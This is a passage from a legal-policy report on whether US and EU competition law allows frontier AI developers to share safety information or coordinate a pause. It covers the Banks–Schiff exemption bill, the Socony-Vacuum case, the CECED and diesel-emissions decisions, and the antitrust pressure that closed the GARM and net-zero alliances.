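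Supporters of clearer rules worry that useful projects never start. Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, calls this overdeterrence in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. He argues that companies will give up a joint project if their own return is uncertain, even when it would greatly benefit society. For example, a shared safety test might be worth 2 million dollars to a developer and 50 million to everyone else. If the developer's lawyers see a 1 per cent chance of a lawsuit that would cost 300 million, the expected loss of 3 million exceeds the developer's own benefit, so it drops the test.

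Just Security argues that researchers who find a weakness need to be able to collaborate at short notice if they realise that a competitor's model has it too. A month-long legal review could leave the competitor's users exposed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute says that the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity does not adequately cover jailbreaks or corrupted training data. The institute wants the agencies to protect safety work, such as preventing a model from behaving in unintended ways, as well as security work.

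According to Lehane, three of the largest developers had already been talking for weeks, which weakens the claim that such companies cannot talk without new protection. His account is weaker evidence about smaller companies with fewer lawyers, or about ideas that OpenAI's lawyers may have excluded from the talks.

The two arguments mostly concern different conduct. Legal uncertainty does the most damage to tests and warnings, which are probably lawful and give incumbents little power over others. The risk of entrenchment is greatest when companies jointly set the pace of progress. Abbott would deny protection to naked agreements on output, so his case for helping AI developers cooperate does not extend to letting them agree to slow down. A narrow protection for warnings, open to small developers as well as large ones, would address much of his concern without giving incumbents the power that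 Ferguson and Gomez fear.

### The Banks and Schiff bill

Congress was considering a narrow protection before Amodei's essay. On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a companion bill in the House. The sponsors were mainly concerned with foreign adversaries. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks' office, presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage, including distillation, which is copying a model through its answers.

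The bill would also cover some of the dangers that concern Amodei. According to NDTV Profit, companies could share information about AI systems escaping human control, biological dangers, cyberattacks, and Chinese firms' efforts to extract data. They could probably share a finding that a model helps with biological weapons, but not one that it flatters users.

Latta also offered the exemption as an amendment to another bill in the House. The wording in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* protects two kinds of exchange from "any provision of the antitrust laws":

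- Two or more "non-Federal entities" may exchange information or assistance about a covered security risk, in good faith and exclusively for a covered security purpose.
- They may also exchange information or assistance for the exclusive purpose of coordinating strategies to reduce covered risks, including by delay.

The term "non-Federal entities" would include Cohere as well as OpenAI, and apparently universities and independent evaluators. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides says the bill is meant to help security researchers as well as AI companies. This partly answers the complaint that only the largest developers would benefit, although a right to share information does not require large companies to share it with small ones.

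The word "exclusively" is a strict condition. If OpenAI warns Google about a group of accounts that are copying both companies' models, the warning protects against a covered risk, but it also protects the companies' income. Because the bill treats distillation as a security risk, the companies would have a good argument that the warning still serves a security purpose. That argument would be much weaker if the same message discussed which customers to charge more.

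The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Sen. Adam Schiff's office lists further limits. Price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation would remain illegal. Companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action, and would bear the burden of proving that the exemption applied. They would also be liable for acting in bad faith or coordinating on anything outside the covered risks.

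PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would let the Attorney General ask a court to stop companies that abused the exemption in ways that harmed competition or increased security risks. The bill would also limit public disclosure of what companies submit. This would keep details of an attack from other attackers, but customers might not learn that competitors had coordinated a delay.

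#### Would it protect a pause?

The bill might protect a short pause tied to a specific danger. PolicyRisk describes "limited delays or restrictions", and the requirement to notify the Department before coordinated action would make little sense if the bill covered only warnings. Suppose developer A finds that its new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A warns B and C, which are about to release similar models. All three notify the Department and agree to wait 30 days while they test a safeguard. Their agreement is close to what the second part of the exemption describes.

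Even here, a plaintiff could argue that the exemption protects discussion of a delay but not the delay itself, because it covers an exchange of "information or assistance" for the purpose of coordinating a delay. The companies would reply that permission to coordinate a delay would be useless if the delay remained illegal, and a court would probably find that persuasive. Congress could settle the point by explicitly protecting the delay.

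The bill fits a general slowdown much less well. If A, B and C agreed to a two-year limit on the computing power they use for training, they could say they wanted to avoid losing control of future models, which is a covered risk. But a plaintiff would answer that the agreement was not a limited delay, that the companies could not identify a dangerous model, and that saving money on computing power was another purpose. The companies would bear the burden of proof on all of this.

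#### The defence bill

Supporters tried to attach the proposal to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes. Gold (2026) reported the attempt in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. NDTV Profit cited one unnamed person who said the proposal had been added to the bill. That is weak evidence that the final text will include it, since negotiators from both chambers can still remove it.

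*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still arguing over the contents of the defence bill in November, when members pushed to add stricter controls on chip exports. In early December it was unclear whether the bill still contained the antitrust provision, so no developer could rely on the exemption. If the provision does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help Schiff, but the president can still veto the bill.

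### Why official approval is not enough

Getting an official's approval is unlikely to let developers avoid this process, because the Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Socony-Vacuum*, the 1940 criminal case about surplus petrol.

During the Depression, small refiners in the Midwest had more petrol than they could store and were selling it cheaply. The large oil companies each took one or more small refiners as "dancing partners" and agreed to buy their surplus. This kept cheap petrol off the market and raised prices. The large companies argued that federal officials had wanted to stabilise the industry.

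The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 exempted conduct from antitrust law if it followed an industry code approved by the president. The companies never obtained approval for their buying programme under that Act. The Court held that it made no difference if officials had known of the programme and tacitly approved it, because "Congress had specified the precise manner and method of securing immunity". The Act also expired in 1935, while the programme was still running.

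The same problem would arise if developers relied on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. In his second essay, Amodei credits the accord with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Each company can admit evaluators on its own, so this part of the accord hardly needs immunity. But the accord would not protect the signatories if they used their meetings to agree on release dates.

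A president's signature on a voluntary accord carries more weight than the officials' silence in the petrol case, and the Justice Department would be unlikely to prosecute companies for doing what the White House had publicly asked. But the signature cannot change the Sherman Act, so a state attorney general or a subscriber could still sue. Woodward's offer of a meeting does not give companies immunity either.

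### Other routes to permission

| Route | Could it cover an agreed pause? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Only if the Justice Department is willing to say it would not sue | The Department, but only as to its present intention |
| New collaboration guidelines | Unlikely | The agencies, until they withdraw them |
| Banks and Schiff bill | Perhaps a short delay tied to a covered risk | Courts in federal antitrust cases; for state claims it depends on how the bill defines antitrust law |
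| Amended research Act | Yes, if Congress adds suitable wording | Courts, for federal and similar state claims |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Possibly, with formal government approval | Courts, for federal and similar state claims |
| Direct regulation | Yes, and no agreement is needed | Every developer the law covers |

**Business review letters** are the easiest route to start because the Justice Department already has a procedure for them. Companies describe a proposed arrangement and supply the relevant documents before they begin. In a good request for joint testing, the companies would specify which models they will test, who will see the results and how they will keep release dates from sales staff. The Department could approve the tests but not a common release date.

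The Department remains free to sue if the arrangement harms competition, but it has said that it has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure. That is valuable reassurance for executives who fear prison, but less so for a company that mainly fears treble damages in a private suit. Mondaq suggests that courts may still find agency guidance persuasive, but judges rarely relied on the old collaboration guidelines.

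**New guidelines** would help companies that cannot afford to request a letter for each project. The agencies withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024, partly because those guidelines did not address rapidly changing technologies such as AI. The inquiry they opened in February 2026 is a chance to do so. Abbott proposes that the agencies ordinarily leave joint research, safety testing and technical standards alone, provided that members compete freely in everything else and keep unrelated business information separate. He also suggests safeguards such as independent administrators and combined data.

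This would make it easier for developers to write a common test, but it would not protect an agreed slowdown from a private suit.

Congress could instead **amend the research Act**, as Felstead proposes, to cover output restrictions tied to specific safety triggers. The Act currently replaces per se condemnation with a test of reasonableness, but under the engineers' case, courts applying that test consider only benefits to competition. If Congress only extended the Act to cover a pause, the pause might therefore avoid the per se rule and still be held unlawful. To prevent that, Congress would have to say that reducing a catastrophic risk counts as a benefit, or exempt the pause outright.

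The Defense Production Act of 1950 already offers a formal route to antitrust protection. Under section 708, the president may invite companies to make a voluntary agreement after finding that conditions pose a direct threat to national defence. Federal officials chair the meetings and keep a record. The government must then certify that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve its purpose. Companies that follow the procedure have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases under federal law and similar state laws, but only for conduct within the agreement's scope.

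The government used this procedure to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic in 2020, and has also used it to secure shipping for the armed forces. These agreements help the government obtain goods and services, whereas an AI pause would hold a product back. Developers could make the plausible but untested argument that the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and that an uncontrolled swarm of agents threatens the internet.

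A more serious obstacle is that the president has to start the process. Two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A later president who took a different view could start the process without a new statute.

Direct regulation would also bind a developer that refused to join an agreement. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Amodei wants a broader power, under which an agency could also block a model that crossed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, before any danger was imminent.

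In September, senators were discussing a separate proposal that would require companies to show that they take reasonable care. Negotiators also considered giving federal courts a role when the government wants to block a model, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Court involvement would make it harder for officials to favour one company, but a contested hearing could take too long to prevent the harm.

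Regulation can entrench incumbents too. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act sets lighter duties for companies that only use other developers' AI tools. This should spare many small businesses the heavier duties. A small company that trains its own frontier model would still have to publish information, plan for severe risks and submit to outside review. But it could comply without joining its larger rivals' meetings, and those rivals would not gain the right to decide when it may release its model.

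## The same agreements under European law

An antitrust waiver from Congress would change only American law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also sell their models in the European Union, where the main rule on agreements between competitors is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Hua and Belfield point out that EU competition law can reach any foreign company with activities or customers in the EU. The European Commission, which enforces that law, can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

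Private claims can cost a company more than the fine. In Britain, a claim against Mastercard on behalf of 46 million consumers sought £14 billion after a Commission decision that imposed no fine. The parties later settled for £200 million.

Developers could not easily leave Europe out of a pause on training, because a model that nobody trains cannot be sold there either. A US antitrust waiver would not help them much under European law. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, companies escape liability if public authorities compelled them to make an agreement, but not if the authorities merely encouraged it. Because a waiver only permits an agreement, a federal law that ordered each company to stop training would give them a much better defence.

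### What Article 101 forbids and permits

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements that may affect trade between EU countries and have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. A restriction "by object" is one so likely to do harm that the Commission does not have to prove its effects. Hua and Belfield's examples include fixing prices, limiting output and paying a competitor to delay a product. For other agreements, the Commission has to examine the effects on the market.

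Under Article 101, an "agreement" can be a gentlemen's agreement or a partial or conditional understanding companies reach while still negotiating, even if they never carry it out. As in the United States, a promise to pause could therefore count as an agreement from the day the developers made it. Article 101 also covers concerted practices, in which companies "knowingly substitute practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition".

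The third paragraph allows a restrictive agreement if the companies prove that it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. The companies cannot eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Hua and Belfield compare this exemption to the American rule of reason, but there are differences that matter to a safety coalition.

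| Question | Section 1 of the Sherman Act | Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Can companies justify the most serious types of agreement? | No, once the court applies the per se rule | In theory, but rarely in practice |
| Who has to prove the benefits? | The defendants, after the plaintiff has shown harm | The companies, on all four conditions |
| What kind of benefit counts? | A benefit to competition | Technical or economic progress, if consumers share in it |
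| Do benefits to outsiders count? | Not as a defence in their own right | Usually only the part that also reaches the product's consumers |

### Washing machines: an agreement the Commission allowed

In September 1997 the European association of appliance makers, CECED, arranged for its members to stop making and importing inefficient washing machines. European labels graded the machines from A to G. With some exceptions, the members would drop grades E, F and G after 1997 and grade D after 1999. An independent consultant would collect each company's figures and give the others only the totals. The agreement was open to newcomers and ended in 2001.

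The European Commission's reasons appear in the Spanish text of its decision, *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000). The printed date must be wrong, because the text cites a regulation of June 1999. The Commission's newsletter dates the decision 24 January 2000.

The members supplied about 95 per cent of the market by then, and the agreement would remove 1,718 of the 2,730 models on sale in 1995. Machines in grades D to G made up only 10 or 11 per cent of sales in 1997. The Commission still found a restriction by object, because the members had competed on energy efficiency and each now knew that the others would not offer cheap, inefficient machines. It also found that members had broken the first paragraph before signing anything, because they had felt bound since 1996 to act in the spirit of the agreement they were negotiating.

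The Commission then allowed the agreement under the third paragraph. Meeting the standard added €6.30 to €60 to the cost of making a machine. Buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months, and the average machine lasted 12 years. The Commission considered a looser industry target, information campaigns and the EU's ecolabel, but concluded that none would work as well. The makers could still compete on price, brand and technical features.

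The Commission also put a monetary value on the pollution that the agreement would prevent, using €41 to €61 per tonne of carbon dioxide and similar estimates for two other gases. It calculated that the benefits to society would be more than seven times the extra cost to buyers, and wrote that these benefits would give consumers a fair share even if individual buyers gained nothing. This reasoning is especially helpful to a safety coalition because it lets a benefit to society justify a restriction on what customers can buy.

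The design of an agreement can matter as much as its aim. The European Commission's *EC Competition Policy Newsletter* (2000) compares CECED with an agreement among makers of electric motors, who held about 80 per cent of their market. The motor makers promised to halve their joint sales of the least efficient motors by the end of 2003, but each company could decide how much to contribute. The Commission found no appreciable restriction of competition, so it did not need to consider the four conditions. The markets also differed, since motor makers hardly competed on efficiency. Frontier developers do compete on capability, so a joint target for slowing down would be harder to defend, even if each company chose its own contribution.

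### Chicken: when consumers value the benefit too little

Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors wanted to improve the lives of chickens raised for meat. Under an agreement called Chicken of Tomorrow, all fresh chicken sold in supermarkets by 2020 would be raised to a higher standard of welfare, with fewer antibiotics and lower emissions. Shoppers would no longer have been able to buy the cheapest chicken.

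The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, asked consumers what these improvements were worth to them. It found that they would pay about €0.82 more per kilogram of chicken fillet, while the improvements would cost about €1.46. The agreement would therefore have left the average buyer €0.64 worse off per kilogram. On 26 January 2015 the ACM announced that the agreement restricted competition and did not qualify for an exemption (van der Veer, 2015, *Valuing sustainability*).

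The chickens' welfare counted in this calculation only to the extent that shoppers were willing to pay for it. If a regulator treated AI in the same way, it would count the harm a cyberattack does to strangers only as far as subscribers would pay to prevent it.

Such surveys may also underestimate what people would pay once habits have changed. The economist Inderst, using data from the Dutch authority, argues that an agreement can create a new social norm and so raise the price consumers are willing to pay. If every shop sells better chicken, shoppers may come to expect it. Something similar could happen with AI safety, but a company could make the same prediction about almost any restriction. A regulator would need evidence that preferences were likely to change, and would probably start with what consumers want now.

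### Diesel cars: an agreement to do no more than the law requires

The Commission's 2021 decision against German carmakers concerned a system that sprays a urea solution (AdBlue) into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about the system. They already had the technology to clean exhaust more thoroughly, but according to the Commission, they colluded for five years to avoid competing on "cleaning better than what is required by law", as quoted in Transport & Environment's *Carmakers cannot be trusted after €875m fine for delaying cleaner cars* (2021).

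The fines came to €875,189,000, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*. La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules* puts Volkswagen's share at about €502 million and BMW's at about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, avoiding a fine of about €727 million, according to Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission*. Members of a pause agreement would have the same incentive to report it, since the first to do so could escape the fine while its rivals paid.

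The car emissions case was the first in which the Commission treated collusion on limiting technical development as a cartel, according to Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel*. Because the case was novel, the Commission cut every carmaker's fine by 20 per cent (Kramer Levin, *Car emissions case*). The carmakers settled, so no court tested the reasoning.

According to Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021), the Commission did not object to the carmakers' standard shape for the AdBlue filler neck, their discussions of the fluid's quality or their joint development of dosing software. None of this work stopped a company from building a cleaner car. As in the American smog case, the offence was removing the risk that a rival would do better.

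For AI, the closest parallel is an agreement not to exceed a legal safety standard. Suppose a law requires developers to block 90 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons, and three companies that could block 99 per cent agree to stop at 90 because stronger filters annoy paying customers. That agreement would be very similar to the carmakers'. A pause has the opposite aim, because developers would give up sales to reduce a danger. But it also limits technical development, so developers could not assume that their better motive would distinguish them from the carmakers.

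### Joint testing and a pause under the 2023 guidelines

In 2023 the Commission added a chapter on sustainability agreements to its guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Its list of sustainability goals includes human rights and resilient infrastructure as well as the environment. AI safety is not on the list, but the list is open-ended. The chapter would be a useful guide even if the Commission decided that AI safety fell outside it, because the four conditions for exemption come from the treaty and apply to every kind of agreement.

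Under the guidelines, a genuine sustainability purpose can raise enough doubt about whether an agreement is a restriction by object that the Commission has to examine its effects. American courts do not give good motives this role. The guidelines make an exception for agreements that use the purpose as a disguise, for example to limit output or innovation. Developers who wanted to pause would therefore need records showing that they decided to do so because of a failed test, not to save money on training.

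Joint testing may not need an exemption. Two developers that run the same test on released models and decide separately what to do about the results hardly restrict competition. The conditions for exemption become important if the developers exchange results on unreleased models, because those results can reveal launch plans.

#### Is there a real benefit?

The Commission wants benefits to be "objective, concrete and verifiable". Testers can meet this standard by listing the faults they found and showing that the developer repaired them. Hua and Belfield think companies are most likely to show a gain when they combine complementary skills. If one company is good at finding hidden goals in a model and another employs biologists, each can find faults the other would miss.

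The benefits of a pause are harder to verify. The companies would have to explain how six weeks without training would reduce a particular danger and estimate by how much. If no figures exist, the Commission may accept other evidence of a clear benefit to consumers, and it gives particular weight to reports by public authorities and recognised academic bodies. A government institute's finding that a model can help make a pathogen, and that a safeguard will take six weeks to build, would support the companies' case much more than their own forecasts.

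#### Is the restriction indispensable?

Companies that test jointly might be able to learn as much with less sharing, for example if an independent evaluator ran the test and sent each developer only its own results. If they could, exchanging full reports on unreleased models might fail this condition, although the testing itself would pass.

The race between developers is a stronger argument for a joint pause under European law than under American law. The Supreme Court told the engineers that they could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition was harmful. The Commission, however, accepts that companies may sometimes need to cooperate because the first to adopt a costlier, more sustainable product would lose out to its rivals. Developers could likewise argue that any one of them would lose out by pausing alone.

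The companies would still have to justify each term. A short freeze for testing might be indispensable, but a rule that keeps a developer paused after its own model has passed testing would probably fail, since that developer could resume without adding to the danger. The companies would also need to go beyond what regulation already requires. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks, and under the guidelines companies cannot claim to need an agreement merely to comply with the law.

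#### Would enough competition remain?

Testing leaves developers free to compete on price, quality and release dates, provided they plan these separately. A pause can also be acceptable, even an industry-wide one, if the members compete vigorously on something important. The guidelines also allow a temporary loss of competition that has no lasting effect.

The Commission gives the example of washing-machine makers with almost 100 per cent of the market who agree to phase out inefficient models. It expects this agreement to qualify, partly because the makers can still compete on price and innovation. AI developers who agreed to stop training, however, would be restricting innovation. A six-week stop followed by unrestricted development might be acceptable, but a two-year limit on computing power would be much harder to defend, because a company might never regain a lead it had given up.

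### Does all of humanity count as the consumer?

The second condition requires that "consumers", meaning the product's direct and indirect customers, receive a fair share of the benefits. A pause that prevents a pandemic benefits everyone, but the benefits must at least compensate these customers for the harm the agreement does them. The guidelines divide benefits into three kinds.

Some benefits come from using the product, as when a hospital that buys a better-tested model gets fewer wrong answers. Others come from customers' concern for other people, which the companies can measure by asking what customers would pay, as the Dutch authority did with chicken. Collective benefits reach a wider part of society whether or not customers care about them. The Commission counts collective benefits only if the product's consumers substantially overlap with the group that benefits, or are part of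 it, and only to the extent that those consumers themselves gain.

The Commission illustrates this with fuel and cotton. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of that benefit counts. Europeans who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton do not live where the cotton grows, so the cleaner water there counts only if they are willing to pay for it.

A catastrophe that could kill people everywhere is closer to the fuel example, because AI subscribers would be among the victims. Suppose a pause costs each subscriber €4 in delayed improvements, and each would pay €3 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. If the pause reduces each subscriber's risk by two in a million, it is worth €6 to that subscriber. For a danger this large, the benefit exceeds the harm even if the Commission counts only subscribers, so developers would not need to persuade it that all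 of humanity is the consumer.

But they would have to prove the two-in-a-million figure, which is much harder than pricing a tonne of carbon dioxide. The Commission warns that the overlap between customers and beneficiaries is less likely to be substantial when benefits are spread across a large section of society, and it gives less weight to benefits that arrive later. The argument also fails for more local dangers. If a model could help attackers poison the water supply of a country where it has few customers, the case would resemble the cotton example, and protecting the victims would count only for as much as European customers would pay for it.

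Some lawyers had hoped for a more generous rule. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The new sustainability chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) says that benefits outside the market still play a "very minor role", and contrasts this with Austria's approach. A column published by PYMNTS (2023) complains that the treatment of collective benefits is unclear and that the burden of proof is heavy. The Commission was more generous in its CECED decision, where it was prepared to rely on the benefit to society even without any gain to individual buyers. Developers could cite that decision, but they would have to explain why the Commission should follow it over its newer, more detailed guidelines.

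The Dutch and British authorities are more ambitious than the Commission about what counts as a fair share, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines*. Britain's 2023 guidance is most generous to agreements on climate change, counting benefits to all British consumers, not only those who buy the product. An AI catastrophe would also affect people who had bought nothing, so developers could ask for similar treatment, but the guidance does not guarantee it. British approval would not protect them in the EU, because Britain has applied its own competition law since leaving.

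### Agreements that are easier to defend in Europe

Hua and Belfield examine fourteen forms of cooperation and conclude that, with careful design, they should not raise serious competition concerns. Two are meant for a later stage of AI development: OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, and a "windfall clause", by which a company promises to redistribute profits above a certain threshold. The others build trust in the near term, for example by having companies exchange information, monitor each other and set standards. They suggest either designing the cooperation so that it does not restrict competition or gathering evidence that it meets the four conditions. They wrote before the diesel decision and the 2023 guidelines, which show more clearly when a technical agreement risks breaking competition law and how a standard can avoid that risk.

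The guidelines offer a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards. A common test for biological weapons risks would fit its conditions well if:

- every interested developer could help to write the test, and outsiders could adopt it later on equal terms
- nobody forced it on companies that did not want it
- members could set themselves stricter limits
- members exchanged only the sensitive information that the test required
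- the test did not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the members' combined market share was no more than 20 per cent.

The leading developers' combined market share would exceed 20 per cent, so they would have to show that their agreement would not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. A test alone should have little effect on either. Agreements that limit output do not qualify as standards under the guidelines, so a rule that members must withhold every model that fails the test would need its own assessment under Article 101.

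The appliance makers could ask the Commission for a formal decision exempting their agreement. Since 2004 companies have had to assess their own agreements, but the Commission offers informal guidance on new or unresolved questions. Before signing anything, developers could ask about a particular test or a short pause. A favourable letter would make a fine less likely, but it would not bind a court.

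Governments could remove much of the uncertainty with a treaty. Under the guidelines, companies may agree to comply with sufficiently precise requirements in a binding international treaty, even if a country that signed it has not fully enforced them. If a treaty banned training above a stated capability threshold without certain safeguards, developers could agree to observe the ban without having to prove the four conditions. A treaty that only required them to develop AI responsibly would be too vague to qualify.

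## Alliances that shrank or closed under antitrust pressure

A safety coalition that satisfied the European guidelines could still be sued in the United States, and the threat of lawsuits has helped to end coalitions in other industries. Since 2023, an alliance of advertisers and climate alliances of insurers and banks have closed after antitrust accusations. A climate alliance of asset managers suspended its work for a year. When members left these four alliances, no court had found that any of the alliances had broken the law, and no court appears to have done so since. By contrast, a deal between four carmakers and California survived a federal investigation.

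### The advertisers' alliance

The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body based in Belgium, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019. GARM wrote common standards for "brand safety", which means keeping advertisements away from content that could damage the advertiser's reputation.

On 6 August 2024 Elon Musk's social network X sued the federation and several advertisers, alleging that they had conspired through GARM to withhold billions of dollars in advertising. Two days later GARM said it would halt its activities because it could not afford to fight the suit (Webster 2024). In its closing statement, GARM said that the allegations had drained its resources and finances, according to Marketing Week's *WFA makes ‘difficult decision’ to discontinue GARM following X lawsuit*. The suit alone can hardly have drained them in so few days. GARM had also been under political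 attack, and in July a commentator had told Congress that it colluded to censor speech.

Unilever left the case in October 2024 after reaching an agreement with X, according to a copy of The Verge's coverage on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2024). The other defendants kept contesting the suit, and a federal judge in Dallas dismissed it in March 2026, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). Judge Jane Boyle held that X's allegations would not support an antitrust claim even if true, because X had not suffered an antitrust injury, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. She did not rule that GARM's standards were lawful.

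The ruling came nineteen months after GARM closed. In July 2026 the federation settled with X, although it had won in the trial court, and announced that it would not restart GARM or form a similar initiative (World Federation of Advertisers' *WFA and X settle over GARM litigation* (2026)).

X is still pursuing ten advertisers on appeal. The Justice Department supports X on the question of injury but takes no position on whether the advertisers broke the law, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*. The Department argues that X's losses result from an alleged agreement among advertisers not to compete with each other for space on the platform. The law professor Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, draws on the engineers' case to argue that when members of a trade association bargain jointly, they directly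 harm the company they bargain with. The advertisers answered in early November that X sued only because it had lost customers to competitors (Perlman, 2026, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

Suppose AI developers agree to rent computing power only from data centres that meet a security standard. If the appeals court accepts the Department's argument, a data-centre company that loses their business could more easily sue, even though it does not compete with them.

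GARM's closure did not protect the companies that had used its standards. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding on brand safety, partly through GARM. Together with three alleged co-conspirators, they control more than $81 billion in American advertising purchases, according to Proskauer's *Ad Deal Signals Viewpoint Suppression Is a Risk*. According to the complaint, websites carrying so-called misinformation fell below the agencies' common floor and risked losing all advertising revenue (MediaPost's *FTC* (2026)). The three agencies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing (Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*). The FTC later announced a similar proposed order against a fourth agency, Havas.

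There is little sign that advertisers returned to X after GARM closed. Social Media Today's *X loses lawsuit alleging advertisers' boycott was politically motivated* argues that the suit failed to bring them back, and that they had stayed away because of changes Musk made to the platform. The advertisers say they each decided independently. This is their legal defence, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with companies keeping their own safety rules after a common standard ends.

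### Insurers, asset managers and banks

The United Nations backed the three climate alliances, whose members promised to bring the greenhouse gas emissions linked to their insurance, investments or loans to net zero by 2050. Republican state officials argued that this could amount to a boycott, because if competing banks agree to stop lending to oil companies, those companies cannot turn to a rival bank.

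| Alliance | Members at or near its peak | Losses | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | About 30 | Down to 17 members by 31 May 2023 | Closed in 2024 |
| Asset managers | More than 330 | BlackRock and 32 other American firms left from January 2025 | Running again with looser rules and more than 250 members |
| Banks | Nearly 150 | 18 departures between October 2024 and July 2025 | Closed on 3 October 2025 |

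Munich Re, a founding member of the **insurers' alliance**, left at the end of March 2023. Its chief executive said that insurers could do so little together without "material antitrust risks" that the company would pursue its climate goals alone, according to Carrier Management (2023). Zurich and Hannover Re also left that spring. In mid-May the attorneys general of 23 states wrote to members to request documents about their commitments to collaborate, as the Utah Attorney General (2023) announced. By 2 June the alliance had lost 12 of its 28 remaining members (Wilkes (2023), in *Breakup of Insurers’ Climate Coalition Driven by U.S. Regulation Fears*). Even AXA, which chaired the alliance, had gone, according to Gangcuangco (2023), in *Who remain with Net-Zero Insurance Alliance?*

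The federal antitrust agencies had taken no public position when Rives and Barrett (2023) described the departures in June. The states could do this much damage without federal help because they are the main insurance regulators in the United States.

In late 2024 Texas and other states sued the **asset managers** BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their combined shareholdings in coal companies to reduce coal production, which raised energy prices. The states cited the firms' membership of climate groups such as the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. BlackRock left the initiative in early 2025, saying that membership had "subjected us to legal inquiries from various public officials", as quoted in ESG Today's *Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative Relaunches*. The initiative suspended its main activities soon afterwards.

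The net zero investment group reopened in February 2026 without explicitly requiring members to align their investments with net zero by 2050 or to set shorter-term targets (Cyprus Mail's *Net zero investment group drops 2050 target after US political backlash* (2026)), so members can now join while making few commitments to each other.

Leaving the initiative did not protect Vanguard from being sued. It quit in December 2022, and the states sued it two years later. In February 2026 it agreed to pay them $29.5 million and not to direct the business strategies of companies whose shares it holds, or try to influence those companies by threatening to sell the shares, according to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026). It also promised to supply documents and witnesses against BlackRock and State Street. In November a judge narrowed the case against those two companies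 but let Iowa and Nebraska continue with claims on behalf of electricity consumers (Jarvis (2026), in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*).

The **banks' alliance** lasted longer under pressure. Nineteen Republican attorneys general began investigating leading American banks over their membership in 2022, but the largest banks stayed for another two years. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo followed within weeks, and Canada's largest banks left after them (Trade Treasury Payments). In August 2025 the alliance paused its work and asked the remaining members to vote on replacing membership with guidance, while still urging banks to carry out their commitments (UNEP FI, 2025). It closed immediately after the vote in October and left its guidance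 available to any bank (Insurance Journal, *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*, 2025).

### Legal risk, politics or profit?

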